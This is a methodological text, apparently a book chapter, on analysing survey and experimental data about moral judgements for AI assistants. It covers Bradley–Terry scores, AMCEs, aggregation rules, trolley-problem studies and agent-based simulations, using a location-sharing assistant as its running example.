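The choice between an ordinary mixed model and an ordinal model matters most near the ends of the scale. Suppose the cut-offs are one unit apart, from −2.5 to 2.5, and the companion's objection lowers v by one unit everywhere. At the restaurant, where v starts at 0, the average rating falls from 4.0 to 3.1. At the clinic, where v starts at −3, it falls only from 1.7 to 1.3, because ratings can't go below 1. The estimated effect of the objection would be less than half as large at the clinic in the ordinary mixed model, but the same in both places in the ordinal model. Researchers who claim that a factor matters more in one place than another should fit both models and be cautious if the results differ.

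### Choices between options

When respondents choose between two assistants, there are no ratings to average. One way to analyse the choices is to give each option a score. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people choose option a over option b is

P(a over b) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where a and b are the options' scores. The researcher finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If "ask first" scores 1, "friends" 0 and "everyone" −1, the model predicts that people choose "ask first" over "friends" 73 percent of the time and over "everyone" 88 percent of the time. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that an option is neutral or acceptable.

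The scores also don't measure how much better one option is. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make this objection to a study of kidney exchange that turned choice probabilities into weights for types of patient. If people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, helping the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much to society. Nearly everyone might choose the young patient but consider the difference slight.

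A Bradley–Terry score can also hide a divided population. Suppose 60 percent of people always choose "friends" over "ask first" and 40 percent always choose "ask first". The model gives a score difference of 0.41, the same as if every person chose "friends" 60 percent of the time.

Researchers usually summarise conjoint experiments with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed in 2014 in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. The AMCE is the effect of one feature, averaged over random combinations of the option's other features and random competitors. Because the computer assigns the features at random, researchers can estimate the AMCE by subtracting one choice rate from the other. If people chose assistants that ask first 60 percent of the time and assistants that don't 40 percent of the time, the AMCE of asking is 0.20.

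The AMCE of a level is always measured relative to a baseline, which causes problems when researchers compare groups of people. In the invented example below, the marginal mean is the percentage of times people chose an assistant with the given policy.

| Policy | Marginal mean, users | Marginal mean, companions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 45% |
| Friends | 50% | 35% |
| Ask first | 70% | 70% |

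Differences in AMCEs between groups depend on the baseline, so they can misrepresent differences in preference. Users and companions choose "ask first" equally often, but its AMCE is 40 points among users and 25 among companions when the baseline is "everyone", and 20 and 35 when the baseline is "friends". Users therefore seem keener on it in the first case, and companions in the second. For this reason, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which analysed 256,302 regulatory proposals judged by 14,239 people, reports marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in a supplement.

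An AMCE near zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, since opposite effects can cancel out. In an experiment on American elections, the AMCE of a congressional candidate's gender was indistinguishable from zero. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) revisits that experiment and proposes a test of whether gender affects choices in any way, including in combination with other features. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) instead sorts respondents into clusters and estimates an AMCE for each. In an experiment on immigration, people in one cluster cared little about an immigrant's country of origin, while others favoured Germans and put Iraqis last.

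### A positive AMCE for something most people dislike

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the AMCE can even point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference. In a small example of how this happens, assistants differ in two features. X is whether the assistant asks before sharing (x1) or doesn't (x0), and Y is whether it shares with friends or with everyone. All five respondents prefer sharing with friends.

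Three of the five decide by Y, whom the assistant shares with. They consider X, whether the assistant asks, only if both assistants share with the same people, and then they prefer the one that doesn't interrupt them by asking (x0). The other two decide by X, prefer the assistant that asks (x1), and use Y only to break ties.

For someone who decides by Y, asking matters in only half of the random pairs, those in which Y is the same. In these pairs, an assistant that asks loses to one that doesn't, and has an even chance against another that asks, so its chance of being chosen is 0.25. The chance for an assistant that doesn't ask is 0.75. The difference is −0.5 in half of the pairs and zero in the rest, or −0.25 overall. For someone who decides by X, the chances are 0.75 with asking and 0.25 without, a difference of +0.5. The AMCE of asking is then

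(3 × −0.25 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = +0.05.

The AMCE is positive even though three of the five people would rather the assistant didn't ask, all else being equal. This is because the minority who want it to ask care more about this feature.

Defenders of the AMCE reply that it should work this way, because it is meant to estimate how a feature changes an option's expected share of the choices, not how many people prefer the feature. That share depends on how strongly people feel. Most voters might prefer a candidate who is right-handed like them, all else being equal, but handedness would hardly ever decide a vote. In the example, assistants that ask really would win 52.5 percent of choices in random pairs.

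Both sides have the mathematics right, and which is more helpful depends on the decision. Suppose the company will release one assistant that shares with friends, and wants to know whether the assistant should ask. In a direct vote between the two versions, the one that doesn't ask wins by three to two. It would also beat every other possible assistant in a direct vote. But if every possible pair of assistants went to a vote, the version that asks would get 12 votes in total and the version that doesn't would get 11. A company whose customers compare many different assistants might prefer to know these totals.

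Abramson and colleagues show how to calculate limits on the share of respondents who prefer a feature. Conjoint data can rarely determine this share exactly, because each person makes few choices. With eight two-level features, there are 16,384 ways to pair an assistant that asks with one that doesn't, and a respondent might see ten of them. If researchers want to know what the majority prefers, it is simpler to show people two assistants that differ only in whether they ask.

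### From many judgements to one verdict

An assistant has to act in one way, so someone must combine the answers of people who disagree. In this invented example, five people have rated three policies, and the fifth person has been stalked.

| Policy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with friends | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Ask, then share with friends | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |
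| Share with no one | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |

Majority rule selects sharing with friends, which three people like best. Averaging the ratings selects asking first, which has the highest mean. A rule that protects the worst-off selects sharing with no one, because its lowest rating is higher than that of any other policy. All three rules use the same survey data, so the data can't justify choosing one rule over another.

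Each rule for combining judgements rests on a moral assumption. Under majority rule, a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Taking the mean gives weight to strong feelings, but relies on the assumptions that one person's 6 is worth as much as another's and that enough small gains can outweigh a grave loss. Protecting the worst-off lets one person overrule everyone else, even with a careless rating of 1. Some methods, such as VIKOR, compromise by weighing the overall benefit against the largest individual loss.

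Noothigattu and colleagues combined judgements on a much larger scale, using 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. They learned a model of each person's preferences, in which an outcome's utility is a weighted sum of 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. They then averaged everyone's weights to get a single model. When a new dilemma arises, a voting rule applied to that model selects an outcome.

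"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" proves that the choice among common voting rules makes no difference at the last step. Under its model, any rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest average utility. This is convenient for a car that must decide in a fraction of a second. But it also means that the ethical choice is made at the third step, where averaging the weights settles how much each person's view counts.

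The averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 percent of tests with two options, and 95.1 percent with ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for that vote, but this agreement doesn't show that the individual models are right, and each was based on only about 14 choices. In a simulation with artificial voters, the method found the correct winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92.4 percent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from hasty answers to cancel out across so many people. Random mistakes may well cancel out, but averaging won't remove a bias that most visitors share or the effect of a missing answer option.

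Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does to a minority. They imagine two groups whose members all agree among themselves, and represent each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. Averaging produces a third arrow between them, and the minority wins the share of disputed cases given by

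angle between the majority and the average / angle between the majority and the minority.

If a minority of 30 percent is at a right angle to the majority, the average lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or 26 percent, of the disputes. If the groups are 150 degrees apart, the minority wins under 13 percent. The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

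That result assumes honest answers, but the majority can exaggerate its preferences to pull the average back towards its own position. Feffer and colleagues show that if the two groups ever reach a point where neither wants to change its reports, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform than these, and few survey respondents would coordinate their answers. The risk of exaggeration is greater if people know that an agent will act on what they report.

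One alternative is for the agent to follow one randomly chosen person in each case. This gives every group its share of the decisions and removes any reason to lie, but it leaves some decisions to people with extreme views. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies voting rules that aim for proportionality across a series of decisions, and tests them on Moral Machine data with one model per country as the voters. Dividing decisions proportionally would be a fair way to settle whether the location assistant interrupts people to ask, but it would do little for someone hiding from a stalker, because keeping her location private, say, 30 percent of the time is hardly better than never keeping it private.

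*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) proposes choosing rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate ethical principle, but somebody still has to choose that principle. A study that reports a single verdict should at least state which rule produced it, and whether the mean, the majority and the worst-off rating would have produced different verdicts.

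### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers should preregister the analysis for the same reason they preregister the exclusion rules. For the location study, they would specify the main comparison (scenarios with and without an objection), the outcome (the 7-point acceptability rating), the terms in the model and what result would count against the hypothesis. They may still run analyses they think of later, but should report them as exploratory.

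A plan helps only if it is specific. If it compares people with high and low trust in AI, for example, it should state the cut-offs for each group. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* counted answers of 1 to 3 on its 7-point scales as low and 5 to 7 as high, and left out people who answered 4. Other divisions would be just as defensible and could give different results.

Even a researcher who follows the plan exactly can get false positives by running many tests. If an objection has no effect on anyone, testing for an effect in each of 20 separate subgroups gives a 64 percent chance of at least one "significant" result. Chance could account for about 20 of the 59 significant differences that Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix found between samples.

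The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is at or below 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list. It counts that p-value and all the smaller ones as significant. If ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and five above 0.05, the first two are significant under Bonferroni and the first three under Benjamini–Hochberg.

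| Method | Threshold | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for each test | 5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005 for each test | 2 |

Bonferroni's method limits the chance of even one false positive, which suits a study that will make a firm claim about each result. Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results, and is better for searching through many scenarios to find a few worth studying further. Both make real effects harder to detect, so it helps to test fewer hypotheses. The DICES dataset uses only a few broad demographic categories, partly for statistical power, and may therefore miss differences within those groups.

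## Testing whether stated judgements are stable and match conduct

A survey records what people said on one day, usually about something that never happened to them. The objection from Murukannaiah and colleagues, that asking people which values they prefer is likely to be futile and agents should learn from conduct instead, needs four premises, although they state only the first outright:

- Answers to hypothetical moral questions don't predict what people do.
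- This holds for everyday values such as privacy as well as for the dilemmas in moral psychology experiments.
- The agent needs to know what its user would do, rather than what people think of the agent's conduct.
- Conduct is a better guide to people's values than their answers are.

They also point out that preferences depend on context. In their example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, puts safety before privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, he doesn't need to give up that privacy. If the agent asked Charlie only once which value he prefers, it would make mistakes on some trips whatever he answered. This is a good objection to asking people which values they prefer in general, but a scenario that says who is travelling with Charlie avoids it.

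### The mouse experiment

Murukannaiah and colleagues cite an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), reported in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, as evidence for the first premise. In an online questionnaire, 208 students rated how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten trolley-style dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, one at a time. Each saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked. Another 83 students only read about the set-up and said whether they would press the button.

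In the laboratory, 84 percent of the students pressed the button, while 66 percent of the readers said they would. The questionnaire predicted the readers' answers, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no link), but for the students' decisions the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Students whose questionnaire answers were more approving of sacrifice did have fewer doubts about their decision and feel less uncomfortable.

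This doesn't show that there was no link. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.35 of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the readers' 2.14. Only about 31 students let the timer run out, so there was little variation in conduct to predict. One button press is also a poor measure of a lasting disposition, and unreliable measures make correlations look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the act).

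The questionnaire had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.86. If a single press had a reliability of 0.2 (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.5 between the two would appear as only 0.21.

The students were also unsure whether the danger was real. On average, they said they had been 55 percent certain that no shocks would come. But only 12 were completely certain, most felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the sceptics didn't change the conclusions.

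### What the commentaries added

Evans and Brandt (2019) noted that the original analysis did not test whether the two odds ratios differed from each other. One was significant and the other was not, but the difference between them was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed that the study had been too small for this comparison.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the students' ratings of how appropriate it was *not* to sacrifice the one person. They subtracted these from the ratings of how appropriate the sacrifice was, because a choice between two options depends on which appeals more. The difference came close to being a statistically significant predictor of the real decisions (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077). In the original analysis, the data were 5.61 times as likely if judgements and decisions were unrelated as if they were related. With the new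 measure, this ratio fell to 0.95, which favours neither hypothesis.

Bostyn and Roets replied that subtracting the ratings discards information, because a student who approves of both options gets the same score as one who approves of neither. That criticism is fair, but a null result that depends this much on how researchers combine two ratings is a weak basis for calling surveys futile.

Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley dilemmas are most useful for showing why the same people judge two cases differently, and that they don't need to predict how individuals will act. The location study could likewise show that a companion's objection makes sharing less acceptable, even if it couldn't predict which respondents would share their own location.

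### Other experiments with real stakes

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the gap was in the opposite direction. Participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead.

| Participants and stakes | Said they would redirect the harm | Redirected it |
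|---|---|---|
| Students, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
| British participants, children's meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, children's meals | 73% | 49% |

A researcher therefore can't correct survey answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the experiments gave different results because the children were far away and would have received no extra meals without the study, whereas the mice were in the room and seemed about to feel pain. If so, a correction that works in one setting may fail in another.

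These percentages compare groups, but for an agent that serves one user, it matters whether that person's answers predict their conduct. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) tested this with real electric shocks in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. Their 794 participants could let two of the researchers' helpers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. Answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted what people did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an article for a general audience, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

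Participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not predict the second. Both findings can be true, because if 79 percent of people chose a given option in each round (an invented figure) and the two choices were unrelated, 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or 33 percent, would switch. This is a problem for the proposal to learn from conduct, because an agent that had watched the first choice would have been no better at predicting the second.

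In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found a link over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and had them decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier dilemmas were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to always minimise lost bonuses. In the scenarios where saving some people's bonuses meant destroying someone else's, the difference was only 7 points and could have been due to chance. The stakes were also very small.

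These experiments suggest that hypothetical answers weakly predict an individual's conduct. "Futile" is therefore too strong, but a designer who relied on such answers alone would often be wrong about a particular user.

None of the experiments involved privacy, so the premise about everyday values remains largely untested. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge hypothetical dilemmas because they have never been in one. Most people have shared their location or been with someone who did, so their answers about location sharing might be more accurate. But habit and default settings also affect everyday conduct and could make it harder to predict.

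### Predicting oneself and judging an agent

A respondent who answers "Would you share your location here?" is predicting her own conduct, and what she later does can prove her wrong. "Was it acceptable for the assistant to share her location?" calls for a judgement of someone else's act. If a respondent says it was wrong and then shares her own location, her answer may still have been sincere, because people fall short of their own standards and sometimes expect more of a machine.

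The experiments with mice, meals and shocks mostly concern predictions and choices. Colman and colleagues point out that the students who read about the mice said what they would do, but nobody asked them or the students in the laboratory whether pressing the button was right. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) objected that hypothetical dilemmas can be informative even if they don't predict behaviour, because few people face such decisions but many judge those who do. Bostyn and Roets agreed with the core of this argument.

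People's judgements can differ from their conduct even when both concern a real event. Colman and colleagues also describe another experiment with the children's meals, in which people could save the five either by clicking a switch or by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly fewer people thought dragging the photo was permissible than thought clicking the switch was, but the numbers who did each did not differ significantly. Their judgements of what was right were still related to what they did.

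An agent that copies people's conduct can also learn the wrong behaviour. Colman and colleagues cite a study in which people said they would give up more money to spare others mild electric shocks than they actually gave up. An assistant trained on their choices would learn to be less generous than they thought they should be. Some of them might want that, but others would be ashamed of it. Data on conduct can't settle whether the assistant should follow people's choices or their stated judgements.

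Surveys of judgement have a similar problem, because people may judge a hypothetical event differently from a real one. In a further experiment, the possible victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings. Colman and colleagues report that people's moral judgements differed between the real and hypothetical cases. This finding is more relevant to the location study than the mouse experiment is, and it suggests that researchers should also collect judgements of what an agent has actually done.

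The remedy that Murukannaiah and colleagues propose already includes judgements of specific actions. Their agents would learn from what the user does, whether the user approves of what the agent did, and whether other people react positively or negatively. So their argument is mainly against abstract questions about values, and is compatible with asking a user, "Was it right to share your location last night?"

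### Approving of a car and refusing to buy it

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found a gap between what people said was moral and what they said they would buy. In one of their six online surveys, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 if the government did not regulate how the car chose whom to save, and 21 if the law required it to minimise deaths.

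The gap between approval and adoption shows that they are separate constructs. A person can think that all cars should protect the greater number and still, without contradiction, prefer to ride in one that protects her. The gap is not evidence that people act differently from what they say, because nobody in these surveys bought a car.

A designer deciding how the car should treat pedestrians should use the approval answers, because the pedestrians bear the risk and a buyer's preferences may leave them out. The purchase answers are for forecasting sales, but they also matter to the ethics of the decision. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule that deters buyers could delay a safer technology and so lead to more deaths.

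The location assistant raises the same conflict with lower stakes. Students may approve of an assistant that asks before it reveals a companion's whereabouts, but install one that never interrupts them. A company that used only installation data would choose the assistant that never interrupts, and the companion who wanted privacy would have no say. The approval answers are the better basis for the default setting, and the installation data can show how many users would leave because of it. If every company whose assistant asks first loses customers to those whose assistants don't, a rule for all of them would make more sense than removing the request for permission.

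### The same question on another day

Before comparing answers with conduct, researchers need to know whether people would give the same answers again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated the questions with the same people in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On average, people changed their answers to controversial questions about 10 to 18 percent of the time. They changed their answers more often when they took longer to answer and found the decision harder.

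This instability limits how well any model can predict a person's answers. Suppose a respondent gives her usual answer 90 percent of the time and the other answer 10 percent of the time, at random. Her answers on two different days will match with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Even a model that knew her usual answer to every question would be right only 90 percent of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later paper from the same group, repeated the kidney questions with over 400 people in three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, and simple models predicted unstable respondents less well. Predictions also got worse over time, which suggests that some people had really changed their minds.

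Three sessions are enough to look for the difference between people changing their minds and random variation in their answers. The table uses invented data to show how often answers match.

| | Days 1 and 8 | Days 8 and 15 | Days 1 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Lasting changes | 90% | 90% | 82% |

Agreement between a person's answers in different sessions falls as the interval grows if people change their minds for good, but doesn't depend on the interval if answers vary at random. Averaging several answers reduces random variation, but an average of answers from before and after a lasting change may describe a view the person never held.

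A stable answer can still be hard to model. Noothigattu and colleagues modelled each Moral Machine visitor's choices as a weighted sum of features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about their kidney allocation decisions. Some used shortcuts, some changed their opinions, and some lacked confidence in their decisions, for example because they wanted more information. Twenty interviews can't establish how common each of these is, and people may describe their own reasoning inaccurately. But the findings are a reason to test a weighted sum before relying on it.

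For example, a respondent might follow the rule "never share at a clinic, and elsewhere share with friends unless someone objects". A weighted sum could reproduce most of her answers by giving "clinic" a large negative weight. But in a new clinic case, several mild reasons for sharing could together outweigh it, and the sum would wrongly predict that she would share.

### Tests to build into a study

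| Test | How to do it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Ask some of the scenarios again two weeks later, in a new order | Many answers change even in easy cases |
| Held-out scenarios | Fit the model on six of a person's answers and predict the other two | The model does no better than guessing the commonest answer |
| Real settings | With permission, compare answers with the respondent's sharing settings | The two are unrelated even among people who chose their settings |
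| Complaints | Compare ratings of each situation with complaints per thousand shares | People accept a situation in the survey but often complain about it |
| Judgements after use | Let people use the assistant, then ask about things it did | They judge the event differently from the same event in a story |

A two-week interval between the first and repeat questions is a compromise. With a shorter interval people may remember their earlier answers, and with a longer one more of them will have changed their minds. Repeating both easy and difficult scenarios helps to distinguish carelessness from indecision.

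The percentage of correct predictions on held-out scenarios means little by itself. In the mouse experiment, someone who predicted that every student would press the button would have been right 84 percent of the time without knowing anything about them. As an invented example, suppose that always predicting the most common answer in the location study would be right 70 percent of the time, a model is right 80 percent, and answers to repeated questions suggest a ceiling of 90 percent. The model would then have achieved half of the possible improvement over that baseline.

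A user who has never opened the settings page hasn't chosen anything, so stated judgements should be compared with settings only for people who changed or confirmed a setting. Complaints come only from people who noticed a problem and knew where to report it. A co-worker may never learn that the student's phone revealed where he was, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that he accepts it.

Asking people after they have used the assistant comes closest to answering the futility objection, because the event and its consequences are real. To measure how much this affects people's answers, researchers can present the same event as a written story to similar people who haven't used the assistant. They should also survey companions and people who stopped using the assistant early, since without the latter the results will mostly describe satisfied users. *Elessar*'s survey, which asked respondents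 to imagine themselves in each place, is an easier substitute, but the imagined events had no consequences.

### What conduct can't show

People sometimes regret what they do. In the mouse experiment, 59 students gave the highest possible rating for discomfort, but a record of who pressed the button would not have identified them. Similarly, an assistant that sees a user share her location every Friday can't tell whether she is glad to do it or regrets it each time.

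She may also share her location because she has no real choice. Her employer might require it, her partner might get angry when she doesn't, or the app might not work otherwise. An assistant that treated her conduct as a preference would share more readily on her behalf and make her situation worse. If the assistant never offered to ask her before sharing, researchers also can't tell from its records whether she would have preferred that.

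People can act the same way for different reasons, which lead them to act differently later. When Bostyn and his colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions about the shocks, some said they wanted to reduce the total pain. Others thought the pair could bear the pain better because they had each other, or didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. An observer who saw only that someone had left the pair to be shocked could not tell which of the last two reasons they had. But if the pair were moved to separate rooms, someone who had relied on their having each other might choose differently, while someone who was avoiding responsibility would probably still do nothing.

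Learning from conduct also requires watching people. To learn when a user keeps her location private, an assistant must record where she goes, including the places she wants to hide, and often who she is with. In a survey, researchers can instead ask about a hypothetical visit to a clinic, without anyone having to go there.

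## Turning survey answers into simulated agents

A survey can show how people judge each of the location assistant's sharing policies. It can't show what happens when hundreds of users with different wishes keep meeting, and each user's assistant makes decisions that affect the others. To study this, researchers use an agent-based simulation, a program in which many simulated people meet and act according to set rules. Basing the simulated people on survey answers takes six steps:

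1. Choose which answers become attributes of the simulated people.
2. Turn the answers into a utility for each person and outcome.
3. Build a population of the size the simulation needs.
4. Fix the rules of interaction, such as who meets whom, who decides and what the decider knows.
5. Run the simulation, usually several times because it includes chance events.
6. Change the assumptions and see whether the conclusions change too.

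Respondents contribute only to the first three steps, and even there the researcher makes choices that no respondent made.

The role a simulated person plays determines which survey answers to use. The policy a student would choose at a clinic shows what she wants as a user, and her rating of someone else's assistant shows what she would tolerate as a companion. A simulated person who plays both roles needs both answers. A general attitude, such as concern about privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, is a weak substitute because preferences depend on context.

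Some recent simulations assign values to agents in the prompt instead of drawing them from respondents. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), the simulated residents are language models whose prompts include a line such as "You prioritize Benevolence". *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) also writes moral dispositions into prompts. Researchers can use these simulations to explore what might happen if people had certain values, but not to estimate how common those values are.

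### Three ways to assign preferences

The most direct method is to copy individual respondents, as the transport simulation in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* does. A student who would share with friends at a restaurant and with no one at a clinic becomes a simulated person with the same preferences. Copying preserves each person's combination of answers, but it also preserves their careless answers and gives the simulated person no preferences for situations the survey left out.

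Researchers can also sort respondents into types and draw simulated people from each type. Brown and Robinson (2006), in *Effects of heterogeneity in residential preferences on an agent-based model*, tested how much such choices matter in a simulation of households deciding where to live. A survey in southeastern Michigan had revealed seven groups of residents with similar preferences. The simulated households cared about being near services, having attractive surroundings and living among similar neighbours, and the researchers set the strength of these preferences in five ways:

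- at random, without the survey
- at the survey average for everyone
- drawn from one distribution with the survey's mean and standard deviation
- at the average of the household's group
- drawn from a separate distribution for each group

Adding variety to the preferences significantly changed how far the simulated city sprawled and how tightly its houses clustered. Four of the five versions used the same survey, so a conclusion can depend on how researchers convert the answers into agents as well as on what respondents said.

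The third method is to estimate a utility function from people's choices. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They asked 100 people which patient characteristics should count, and the most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs of eight profiles.

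The researchers estimated a Bradley–Terry score for each profile from these 8,092 choices. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003. In the simulation, patients and donors entered and left a pool every day for five years, and the scores only broke ties between matchings that allowed the same number of transplants. About 61.7 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but with them the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones.

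Bradley–Terry scores don't measure how much better one option is than another, so Freedman and colleagues repeated the simulation with scores that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. The results hardly changed. The two sets of scores can lead to different decisions, but such cases must have been rare in the simulated pool. For example, if an exchange can help either the best- and worst-ranked patients or the second- and fourth-ranked ones, the first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against 0.306), while the second pair has the higher total under the equal steps (1.996 against 1.993).

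The order of the profiles therefore matters more than the size of the gaps, and it can depend on the statistical model. The researchers also estimated scores from the three characteristics instead of from whole profiles. Those published scores rank a young heavy drinker above a young patient with cancer in remission, although respondents preferred the patient with cancer. This may be a labelling mistake. The simulations used the whole-profile scores, but a mistake like this would have affected the results far more than the size of the gaps did.

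Pooling everyone's choices also removes disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises the algorithm because it always favours the higher-scoring of two profiles. The original scores for those two young patients, 0.236 and 0.103, imply that people would choose the lower-scoring one about 30 percent of the time, but the algorithm would never choose that patient over the other.

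### From ratings to utilities

A researcher with ratings from 1 to 7 must decide how much weight to give each one. In an invented example, a student gives a 7 to sharing a location with friends and her companion gives it a 2, while both give a 4 to sharing it with no one. If the researcher subtracts 4 from each rating and adds the results, sharing with friends scores 3 − 2 = 1 and sharing with no one scores 0, so the assistant shares the location with friends. If negative results count double, sharing with friends scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the assistant keeps the location private.

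Both conversions preserve the order of each person's ratings, so the ratings can't show which conversion is right. Asking respondents how many pleasant meetings with friends would make up for one unwanted disclosure would show how each person weighs her own gains and losses. It wouldn't show how an assistant should weigh her pleasure against someone else's privacy.

The crowd simulation in *Infectious behaviour* avoids this problem by using survey answers as probabilities of following an instruction. It can estimate how many people comply, but not how good or bad the result is for any of them. To claim that one assistant treats people more fairly than another, a study needs some measure of how they fare.

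### Synthetic populations

A synthetic population is a set of invented people in which each characteristic, and each combination of characteristics, is as common as in a real population. Researchers build one when a simulation needs more people than the survey had respondents. A simpler solution is to copy every respondent several times.

In *Creating Agents and Landscapes for Multiagent Systems from Random Samples*, Berger and Schreinemachers (2006) wanted to simulate every farm household in two Ugandan villages but had survey data for only 106, about 17 percent. They decided against making six copies of each surveyed household, although this would have reproduced the survey averages. Identical households are likely to act alike, so a sudden change in the simulation might only reflect the copying. Copying also multiplies the survey's sampling error and produces only one population, with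 no alternatives to compare.

They drew each household's characteristics at random from the survey distributions instead. In the survey, 35 percent of households had no goats and another 8 percent had one. The program drew a number up to 100 for each simulated household, and gave it no goats if the number was 35 or less, one if it was between 36 and 43, and so on. Large households tend to have more animals and land, so the researchers first divided the sample into nine groups by household size and used separate distributions for each. They then applied three checks:

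- The population's averages had to fall within the survey's confidence intervals.
- Its correlations had to resemble those in the survey.
- Each household had to be plausible, with enough land for its animals, for example.

The location study would have to preserve correlations too. Suppose 40 percent of respondents are very concerned about privacy, 30 percent would share a restaurant visit with everyone, and 2 percent fit both descriptions (invented figures). If the two characteristics were drawn independently, 12 percent of the simulated people would fit both, six times the correct share. Nissen and Saft (2011), in *A Practical Guide for the Initialisation of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how to generate random numbers that reproduce published correlations when the individual answers are unavailable.

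A synthetic population restores variety but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. Berger and Schreinemachers generated 100 populations, and the average household size varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.11 people. The standard error of the survey's estimate was 0.45, about four times as large. The populations were so similar because they all came from the same 106 households. To measure how much the results depend on who took the survey, a researcher has to resample the respondents and build a population from each new sample.

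### Elessar's survey and simulated society

Ajmeri and colleagues used survey answers to set up a simulation of assistants that share their users' locations. They wanted to know whether assistants using their decision method, Elessar, would treat people more fairly than assistants following simpler rules. Of the 58 students they surveyed, 81 percent were men.

The students first rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how uncomfortable they were with sharing personal information online and how far sharing it had led or could lead to bad experiences for them. The researchers used these answers to classify the students as cautious, casual or conscientious (deciding case by case). The students then completed two surveys in which they chose sharing policies for various places and companions. The second survey also named the values that sharing would promote or harm.

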